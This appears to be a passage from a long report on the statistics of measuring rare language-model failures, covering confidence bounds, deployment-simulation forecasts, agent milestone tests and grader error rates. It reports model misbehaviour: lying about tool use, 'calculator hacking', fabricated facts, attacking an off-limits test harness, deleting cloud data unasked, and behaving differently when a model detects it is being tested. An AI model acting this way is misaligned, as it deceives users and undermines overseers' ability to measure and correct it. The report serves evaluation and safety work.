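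The gap is so large because Hoeffding's formula uses only the fact that each result lies between zero and one. It therefore allows for results that vary as much as coin tosses, even though a model that almost never fails gives nearly identical results. When no test fails, the Hoeffding bound shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of tests, while the exact bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of tests. Showing a failure rate of at most one in a billion with 99% confidence takes about 4.6 billion tests without a failure using the exact bound, and about 2.3 billion billion using Hoeffding's.

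Levy and Perl call Hoeffding's bounds "notoriously conservative" and warn that developers might abandon systems that are safe enough. The exact bound could not simply replace Hoeffding's in gRoMA, because the exact bound is for pass-or-fail results and gRoMA averages scores that can take any value between zero and one. GS and colleagues use the exact bound for counts of failures and Hoeffding's for average performance. A regulator who counts failed conversations should use the exact bound, which would work equally well in the two-stage procedure.

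### Related prompts and repeated looks

Testers often break the assumption of independence by writing many versions of the same prompt. Suppose someone creates a million prompts by rewording 10,000 originals a hundred times each. If all the versions of an original always passed or failed together, the million prompts would count as only 10,000 tests. Even if every prompt passed, the example assistant could then still fail 3,000 times a day, instead of 30.

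Related prompts usually agree only some of the time. Survey statisticians approximate the effective sample size as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of prompts in each family and r is the correlation between results in the same family. With a hundred prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, a million prompts are worth about 92,000 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 330 failures a day. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, the 544 prompts form 136 families. A score of 97% would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points if all the prompts were independent, but 2.9 points if each family counted only once.

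A test with no failures cannot reveal the correlation, because every result is the same. The cautious approach is to count each family as one test. If a tester draws families at random and finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the share of families containing a failure is three divided by the number of families tested. The failure rate per prompt cannot be higher than that share. Rewording still helps find failures. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in syntax switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

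Testers can also undermine a bound by looking at the results before deciding when to stop. Ray and Thakkar (2026) explain in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. Suppose a company plans 30 million tests to show that the example assistant fails at most once a day. It finds one failure, consults the table above and extends the test to 47 million. If it finds a second, it extends the test again, to 63 million. A model that fails exactly once a day would have a 5% chance of passing the original test, but 7.6% with one extension allowed and 9.4% with two, and further extensions would raise the chance again.

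Stopping early because the model has failed does no such damage if the company then rejects it. A company that wants to decide during testing when to stop can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed to be valid at every sample size at once. Ray and Thakkar use one in their method and find that it increases the number of tests needed by only a small factor.

The same problem arises when developers fix a failure and test again. Littlewood points out that a fix can introduce a new fault and earlier results give no assurance about the latest fix. The conservative response is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free tests run since the last change. Restarting the count is hard to avoid for a language model, because further training to remove one failure may alter replies to unrelated queries.

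Even restarting the test from zero with each new version leaves some risk if a company does it often enough. Suppose twenty successive versions all have failure rates exactly at the limit. Each has a 5% chance of passing the test without a failure, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

### Agent tasks with several steps

When an agent rarely completes a task with several steps, testers sometimes start it at each step separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses such tests for dangerous tasks, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure. Developers want to prevent the agent from completing these tasks, so completion counts as the failure. In a published test that the paper reanalyses, the agent tried each of four milestones ten times and never succeeded.

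At 97.5% confidence, those forty results are consistent with a chance of success as high as 8.8% at each milestone. If the agent has to pass all four, its chance of doing so is then at most 0.088^4, or about one in 17,000. Forty runs of the whole task without a success would have shown only that the agent completes it less than 8.8% of the time. Testing the milestones separately therefore gives a much lower upper limit, but only if the tester can justify multiplying the probabilities.

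Many attempts may make an agent much more likely to complete the task, depending on how much progress it loses when an attempt fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues count each try at a milestone as one attempt and ask how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. Based on the forty results, the answer is 185 if every failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if it keeps each milestone it has passed.

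The risk grows faster with repeated attempts if an agent keeps its progress after a failure. For an agent that makes B attempts and has a small chance p of success at each of k milestones, the chance of completing the task is roughly B × p^k if failure erases all progress, and (B × p)^k / k! if the agent keeps its progress. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the first figure but multiplies the second by sixteen. A coding agent that saves its work in files is probably closer to the second case.

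Both results assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone never rises above its chance in the test, whatever has happened earlier. A shared cause could break this assumption. Suppose 1% of users give the agent an instruction that makes every step succeed, and without it every step fails. Each step has a 1% success rate, so multiplying the rates for two steps gives one in 10,000, but the agent would complete a two-step task for 1% of users. The agent might also find a route that skips a milestone, or reach one in a better position than the testers had prepared for it.

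### Lessons from life-critical software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) at NASA applied the same arithmetic to aircraft software with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers who checked only its outputs would wait an average of 1.1 million years for a failure with one copy running, about 114,000 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000. Fault-tolerant aircraft systems were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

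Reliability growth models do not shorten testing enough to make it practical. With these models, engineers test a program, fix each bug they find, and extrapolate from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Extending the trend suggested that the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. The estimates for the six programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend continued.

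Littlewood's data also show that debugging has diminishing returns. In one command and control system, the average time to the next failure grew from 289 seconds after 40 failures to 1,054 seconds after 130, while total testing time grew from 6,380 seconds to 74,364. Nearly twelve times as much testing produced less than a fourfold improvement. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so the remaining faults are harder to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In a study of large IBM systems that Littlewood cites, about a third of the faults would each have appeared only once in 5,000 years of operation.

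Engineers also tried running several versions of a program, each written by a different team, and taking the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are difficult for everyone.

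Layers of review around a language model may also fail together. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier and the human testers seemed to have trouble with the same commands. Testers who don't assume that the layers fail independently have to measure the combined failure rate directly, which takes as many tests as before.

These results limit what engineers can demonstrate before deployment, but they do not show that the software is unreliable. Some systems have had very low failure rates in service, as Littlewood notes, but testers could not have proved beforehand that they would.

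### Whether language models are an exception

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second and the target is still a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over ten hours, testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for a failure in a system that receives ten inputs a second. The average wait falls to 32 years at one input an hour and to 16 days at one input a month. They add that slow systems often take longer to process each input, and that testers also have to check whether each answer is correct.

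A language model in a small deployment can come close to this exception. The clinic with a hundred letters a day produces 36,500 a year, so about 110,000 tests without a failure would show that its model averages at most one bad letter a year. The example assistant needs 100,000 times as many tests for the same claim, even if it runs on the same model.

Developers can also run many copies of a language model at once, which makes even the larger test conceivable. If each test conversation takes 30 seconds, 11 billion conversations take about a year with 10,000 running at a time, or 38 days with 100,000. At a tenth of a cent per conversation, the test would cost $11 million. A large company could afford that, but might replace the model before a year-long test finished.

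Checking the answers is harder. At three minutes per letter, people would need about 5,500 hours to grade the clinic's test, which is expensive but possible. The example assistant's test would take about 550 million hours. Software could grade the replies much faster, but even if it wrongly flagged only one good reply in a million, it would raise 11,000 false alarms. Any failures it missed would make the model appear better than it is.

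The exception therefore applies to language models in small deployments where people or software can check the answers cheaply. Generating enough tests to check a rate of one failure a year in a popular assistant may be affordable, but nobody can yet rely on the grading being accurate enough.

### Proof over part of the input space

Testers need fewer samples if they can prove that failures are impossible on most inputs. Ray and Thakkar calculate how many fewer for a target of one failure in a billion, which takes three billion clean tests by sampling alone. If a proof covers all but a thousandth of the traffic, testers can draw every sample from that thousandth, and three million clean tests are enough. If it covers all but a millionth, 3,000 are enough. In general, the number of clean tests needed is about 3w/t, where w is the unproved share of traffic and t is the target failure rate.

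The method alternates between proof and sampling. It uses a solver to try to prove that a program behaves correctly on a whole region of inputs, then samples the regions that the solver cannot settle. In a trial on 126 small programs, it found the exact failure rate for 59. The programs were deterministic and used integer arithmetic, and Ray and Thakkar assumed they knew how often each input occurred. Language models are much harder to analyse. Levy and Perl note that exact verification becomes impractical for neural networks with more than a few thousand neurons.

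Developers can still apply the idea to the ordinary software around a language model. Suppose only one conversation in a thousand gives the example assistant permission to change a customer's database, and engineers have proved that the software blocks such changes in the rest. Testers who want to show that the assistant wipes at most one database a year can then draw all their test cases from the conversations with permission. They would need about 11 million tests without a failure, instead of 11 billion.

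A simple backup can help in a similar way. Littlewood considers a complex main system that fails once in 10,000 demands and a backup simple enough that engineers are 99% sure it has no flaws. Even if a flawed backup always failed when the main system did, the combined failure rate would be one in a million demands. This assumes that whether the backup has a flaw is independent of whether the main system fails, which is more plausible than assuming that two complex programs fail independently.

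Proofs can also contain mistakes, and a correct proof may concern the wrong requirement. If the engineers proved that the assistant could not delete records but forgot that it could overwrite them with blanks, the assistant could still destroy a customer's data in the conversations they had excluded from testing.

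## Drawing test cases from real use

An upper bound from a test with no failures holds only for the mix of queries that the tester sampled. The failure rate in use is the average of the queries' elicitation probabilities, weighted by each query's share of traffic, D(x), where D is the deployment distribution. Testers who sample from a different test distribution, T, weight by T(x) instead and may get a different rate.

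If no query is more than c times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in the tests. Suppose that, if the tests match the example assistant's traffic, 30 million tests without a failure would show that it fails at most once a day. If conversations with an attached file make up 1% of the traffic but only 0.1% of the tests, c is 10 and the bound rises to ten failures a day. If the testers left out attachments, no value of c is large enough. All 100,000 conversations with attachments could fail every day, and another 30 million tests of the same kind would not detect these failures.

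### Hand-written, difficult and representative tests

Testers can write cases themselves, collect cases that earlier models handled badly, or take a random sample of real traffic.

Hand-written cases let testers try situations that users may never have met. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planted a trap in some very hard hacking exercises. The trap was a part of the surrounding test system that was off limits but held an answer. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. The result shows how the two models act in that situation without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, but not how often users would put them in it.

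Collections of past failures are an efficient way to compare models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 broke the harassment policy on 17.8% of difficult prompts, while OpenAI forecast that it would do so in about 0.056% of ordinary replies. A thousand difficult prompts would therefore produce about 178 failures to study, compared with probably one or none from a thousand ordinary prompts. But using the 17.8% rate to predict the example assistant's failures would give 1.78 million abusive replies a day instead of 5,600.

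A new model can also look safer on such a collection merely because the collection contains other models' mistakes. The collection can miss real changes too. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both had perfect scores on OpenAI's difficult prompts about extremism, yet the rate of extremist content in ChatGPT rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4.

A representative sample of real use gives a direct estimate of the failure rate, including failures that nobody thought to write a test for. The sample has to be large because most cases contain no failure.

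### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A new model has no traffic of its own before release. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for getting around this, which it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report the full study in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They delete everything after each chosen message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour missing from the researchers' list. The researchers add any that matter and freeze the grading instructions for every category. The share of replies that a category's grader flags is the forecast of that category's rate after release. Once the new model is released, the researchers run the same graders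 on its real traffic and compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before they reply. The researchers tracked 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Eleven concern unacceptable content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search.

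The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers also left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, and conversations with attached files. Even a perfect forecast would therefore apply only to the rest of ChatGPT's traffic.

Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day, so the main forecasts were blind to the outcome, although the team finished them after the model was already in use.

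### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. Nine of the categories also had a set of difficult prompts, so the researchers could compare the two methods over three releases. In 13 cases, the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. The simulation was wrong about sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

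The gap is less impressive on a closer look. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the prompts predicted no direction of change. On the other ten changes, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven. Only four of the 13 changes were forecast blind, all for GPT-5.4, because the researchers simulated the earlier releases after the fact. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

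OpenAI reports that the forecasts of the rates themselves were off by a median factor of 1.5. A selection for GPT-5.4, given per 100,000 replies, shows how much they varied.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
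| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation correctly forecast this. For fabricated facts, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given a better forecast than the simulation did.

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of failures. The simulation scored better than assuming unchanged rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so they found no overall advantage to using the simulation.

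The researchers point out that the simulation was closer than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the nine that changed less. Large changes matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model. But this comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories chosen because they changed. The developer does not know in advance which categories will change that much.

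Across 60 forecasts for three models, forecast and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most of this correlation arises because some categories are always far more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts correlate with the outcomes at about 0.88, compared with about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

The difficult prompts were a weaker alternative. To turn their scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. The simulation did better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), down from eight of nine (p = 0.006) before the researchers corrected an error in the estimates from the difficult prompts. They made the correction after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the final result as confirmatory.

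### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, a 21-fold error. The simulation showed a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the real rate tripled. If each of the example assistant's conversations had one reply, its developers would have expected 170 cases a day and seen 3,520.

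The same behaviour is also the best evidence that the audit works. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit found it when the researchers later simulated that release. They know of no other significant new misbehaviour in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. The simulation could therefore show that the behaviour existed but still badly misjudge how common it would be in a later model.

An audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found nothing new. The researchers had set a threshold of about 2.9 cases per 100,000 conversations. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They assumed the audit would detect any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. One past success with a fairly common behaviour is weak evidence for that assumption. Even if it holds, a behaviour just below the threshold could occur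 about 280 times a day in the example assistant.

### Changed traffic and unfaithful simulation

A forecast can be wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the model behaves differently in the simulator. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations from its own traffic. If r(A → B) is the failure rate when model A answers conversations taken from model B, then

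forecast / real rate = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / real rate].

The left-hand bracket compares the same model in the same simulator on old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of the change in traffic. The right-hand bracket compares the simulator with ChatGPT itself, using GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4's traffic in both.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulator. With a perfectly faithful simulator, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT, and they have since corrected this. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulator but cannot control what users will ask.

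The two errors can also cancel. If changed traffic made a forecast half what it should be and the simulator doubled it, the forecast would be right by luck. A developer who checked only the final figure would then trust a simulator that was off by a factor of two.

Traffic changed even while a single model was in use. For a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may partly explain this. The researchers sampled from a long period to get broad coverage, but they now think the most recent conversations might have been a better choice.

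These models were all closely related and had similar uses. If a new model can do something its predecessor could not, users will start conversations that the old traffic does not contain. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it leaves out how users respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

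A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. This evaluation awareness is a problem for any test set. Replayed conversations should reduce it, because real users wrote the messages.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They showed transcripts to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The copies labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% for six groups of conventional tests. The copies seemed to rely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations they mislabelled as tests involved homework or users trying out the model.

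The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The model wrote that someone was testing its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 26.8% of a set of tests designed to tempt it into scheming. It reasoned about oversight more generally in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones and 61.9% of the scheming tests.

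These results are strong for ordinary chat but less reassuring for recent agents. When OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's work as a coding agent, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so the comparison is not clean, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 2.8% on the same simulated tasks. OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model showed signs of awareness and still found far fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol. This check misses cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that it has. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in November 2026 OpenAI reported still more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

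### Simulating tools for agents

Agent sessions are harder to replay than chats because each call to an outside tool can depend on files or websites that have since changed. Testers could give the new model access to the live systems, but the model might then do the damage they are trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate tools. They took about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to its coding agent, Codex, when it ran on GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5 redo the last part of each. Whenever GPT-5.5 called a tool, GPT-5.4 supplied the response. GPT-5.4 could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. It could also run commands in the copied code and return the real output.

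To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also GPT-5.4, the real and simulated versions of the same task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A better judge might still have detected a difference. In later tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and chose the simulated version 42% of the time for its own work and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra's. The agents had changed too, so the judge may not be the only reason for the drop.

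### Public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to have their conversations published. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations.

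Estimates from WildChat differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private traffic. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider can therefore use WildChat to see roughly which failures are common, but not to settle a close comparison between two models.

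Outsiders usually cannot read a model's chain of thought either. When the graders worked without it, the average error for the misconduct categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The method may work less well for other companies' models, because WildChat came from people using OpenAI's. Outsiders can also learn little from it about agents, whose traffic is very different from chats from 2023.

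### Forecasts in later safety reports

OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts, but it has had trouble checking them. In April 2026 it described the method behind its GPT-5.5 forecasts as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explained that the simulation had since changed too much for anyone to fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. OpenAI said it would prioritize making such comparisons possible in future.

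OpenAI forecast about the same overall amount of unacceptable content in ChatGPT for GPT-5.6 Sol as for GPT-5.5. The only statistically significant changes it forecast were a 40% rise in sexual content and a fall of about 40% in harmful replies on mental health. OpenAI used a 10% significance level for each category and did not correct for the number of categories, so about one category in ten could have shown a significant change even if nothing had changed.

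OpenAI tested the simulator by having GPT-5.5 answer conversations from its own traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for unacceptable content and 1.5 for misconduct. These results support the claim that the simulator has improved, but the test does not cover the whole forecast because it leaves out any change in traffic between one model and the next.

The forecast for coding agents has more support. In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its own staff used the model. Some of the replayed tasks came from staff who were already using an early version of Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based on GPT-5.5's traffic alone.

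In September 2026 OpenAI forecast that GPT-6 Astra would commit serious misconduct less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It had replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misconduct in 73 tasks with Sol and 34 with Astra. If the flags were independent, an improvement is likely, but Astra's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70% of Sol's.

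The monitor gave neither model its highest severity rating, which OpenAI reserves for misconduct that forms part of a broader plan. By the three-over-n rule, finding no such cases in 54,218 independent tasks puts the rate below about 5.5 in 100,000. This bound applies only to what the monitor can detect in simulated work for OpenAI's staff. OpenAI warns that its staff use the models differently from customers, and it treats these results as evidence about internal risk.

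### Failures too rare to replay

OpenAI does not expect the method, at the size of the 2026 study, to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure at exactly that rate would appear once on average in 200,000 replayed conversations, with a 37% chance of not appearing at all. The example assistant would produce 50 such failures a day if each of its conversations had one reply.

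Ten times as many replays lower this limit only tenfold, so even a million replays would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for this oversampling. They add that even this would miss a failure that depends on a new ability if none of the old conversations leads the model to use that ability.

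## Grading outputs when failures are rare

After replaying ten million conversations, a developer still needs a grader to decide which replies failed. If the model fails only once in a million conversations, a grader that is wrong once in a thousand makes about a thousand mistakes for every real failure, even though it would be accurate enough to mark an exam.

### Writing down what counts as a failure

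A grader needs a written definition of failure that covers the reply as well as the query. A model can safely refuse a dangerous request, or give dangerous advice in answer to an innocent-looking question. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades each query and reply together in its test of Chinese-language safety. Its rules also settle cases on which graders might otherwise disagree. For example, a model fails if it translates or encodes harmful text, unless the reply clearly presents the text as something to criticise or guard against.

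Evaluators also have to decide whether advice must work to count as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of model graders, had people score replies from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or more as harmful, where 3 meant the model had partly complied. Instructions could count as harmful even if they would fail in practice. A company that worries mainly about injuries might count only instructions that work.

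Experts disagree even when they have detailed guidance. OpenAI wrote guides to good and bad replies for users in distress, but the clinicians who rated its models' replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Yang and colleagues label such cases "disputed" and leave them out of the failure rate. They had 465 disputed replies and 7,079 unsafe ones, so leaving them out made little difference. This choice would matter much more for the example assistant. If it clearly failed once a day and people disagreed about just one conversation in 100,000, there would be 100 disputed cases a day, and its failure rate would depend almost entirely on how the company counted them.

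### Sensitivity and false positives

People can apply a subtle definition of failure, but they are slow and tend to miss rare targets. Software rules are cheap and work well when a failure has a precise form, such as a deleted file, but they do worse on open-ended text. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used a word list to find users mistreating an assistant, and only about 40% of the flags it checked were right. Some of the mistaken flags were for harmless instructions to answer "yes or no", which matched the list's patterns for demanding language. Model graders are language models that judge an output against the definition, and they cost less than people but more than rules.

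A grader's sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags.

Graders' error rates are sometimes calculated from the wrong total. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a model grader with human labels on 270 replies and reported a miss rate of 9.6% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%. Those rates come from dividing the 26 misses and ten false flags by all 270 replies. The paper's other figures imply that about 195 replies were unsafe and 75 were safe, so the grader missed about 13% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones.

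### Ten failures in ten million conversations

Suppose that a faulty version of the example assistant fails ten times a day, or once in a million conversations. A grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% checks all ten million. It flags nine of the ten failures and about 10,000 acceptable conversations, so only about one flag in 1,100 is real. In general, the share of flags that are real is

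p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the failure rate. For half of the flags to be real, f would have to be about as small as p × s, which here is nine in ten million. Someone who reported the share of flagged conversations as the failure rate would overstate it a thousandfold.

OpenAI compares detecting rare conversations to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It accepts some false positives because a stricter system would miss more of the relevant conversations.

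### When a clean record means little

A grader that misses failures creates the opposite danger. A failure appears in the results only if it happens and the grader flags it, which has probability p × s. When n tests produce no confirmed failures, the three-over-n rule therefore limits p × s, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate itself is about

3 / (n × s).

After 30 million clean tests, the bound for the example assistant is one failure a day if the grader catches every failure, but ten a day if it catches one in ten. If the grader catches none, no number of clean tests can bound the failure rate.

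The result also depends on the reviewers who dismiss the grader's false flags. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the 30 million tests would produce about 30,000 false flags for people to read. If the reviewers recognised only 70% of the real failures that the grader flagged, a grader's sensitivity of 90% would effectively fall to 63%, and the bound would rise to 1.6 failures a day.

### How often model graders are wrong

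Published error rates are far higher than those in the worked example. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses several models together to grade replies to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. This combined grader missed 16.4% of the hazardous replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Its developers accepted more false flags to keep misses low. *AILuminate* (2025), an earlier MLCommons benchmark, explains this choice by noting that most models it tests seldom produce unsafe replies, so the grader must catch the few that occur.

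At those error rates, the grader would wrongly flag 37.9% of replies from a model that never gave a hazardous one. The benchmark therefore compares each model with a fixed reference system instead of treating its score as a precise failure rate. Jailbreaks often produce strange replies that people also find hard to grade, so the same grader would probably do better on ordinary conversations. But its false-positive rate would have to fall almost 400-fold to match the worked example.

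*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports still worse results. The researchers attacked four open models and had people label 6,642 replies that one model grader had flagged as harmful. People judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. On a balanced subset, four other graders did little better than guessing. However, the researchers labelled only flagged replies, because checking the rest would have cost too much. This excluded plain refusals, which are easy to grade, so the result probably understates the graders' accuracy on all replies. Without labels for the unflagged replies, the study also cannot show how many harmful ones the first grader missed.

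False positives are a particular problem when testers sample many replies to each query and count any flag as a success for the attacker. One attack in the study, which made as many as 10,000 attempts per query, appeared to be the most successful in one comparison but came last once the researchers accounted for false positives.

Sensitivity also depends on what the failure looks like. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of the replies raised a grader's miss rate by as much as 24 percentage points. Altering harmful replies to deceive the grader could make some graders pass all of them. Yang and colleagues compared seven safety graders, and none had both the highest sensitivity and the lowest false-positive rate. All seven missed more harmful messages when the first characters of successive lines spelled them out. *LLM Judges Inconsistently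 Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A company that measures its grader on violent content could therefore badly overestimate how many dangerous financial recommendations it catches.

### Correcting a measured rate

If a company knows s and f, it can correct for them. Let m be the share of outputs that the grader flags. These flags include real failures and mistakes, so, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out,

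m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

p = (m − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical tests. It works well when failures are common. If the MLCommons grader flagged half of a model's replies, the corrected rate would be (0.5 − 0.379) / (0.836 − 0.379), or about 26%.

When the true rate is far below f, the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and a tiny error in either can be larger than the true answer. In the worked example, the grader flags about 10,009 conversations. Subtracting 10,000 expected mistakes and dividing by 0.899 correctly gives ten failures. But if the company thought f was 0.099% instead of 0.1%, it would estimate 121 failures a day. If it thought f was 0.101%, it would estimate minus 101. Even if it knew f exactly, the number of false flags would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 100 a day, which is ten times the number of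 real failures.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected estimate. Written for failures, it is approximately

[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/a + p² × s(1 − s)/b] / (s − f)²,

where a and b are the numbers of acceptable outputs and failures that people have labelled to measure the grader. When p is tiny, the last term almost disappears, but the uncertainty about f remains. To bring that part of the standard error down to five failures a day in the worked example, people would have to label about five billion acceptable conversations.

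It might be better to use those labels to grade the test outputs directly. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a grader that is right 90% of the time on both good and bad outputs gives a more precise estimate than human grading alone only if the true failure rate is between about 17% and 83%. For a grader that is right 99% of the time, the range is about 1% to 99%. None of the seven models they tried as graders was accurate enough to improve on human grading alone on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, although one was on an easier benchmark.

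One advantage of the correction for rare failures is that the labelled set can contain a much larger share of failures than the real traffic, as long as s and f are the same in both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can go badly wrong when s and f differ. On one set of biology questions, a grader's s − f was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using labels from only one model to correct both models' scores could rank the worse model first with high confidence.

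### Grading in stages

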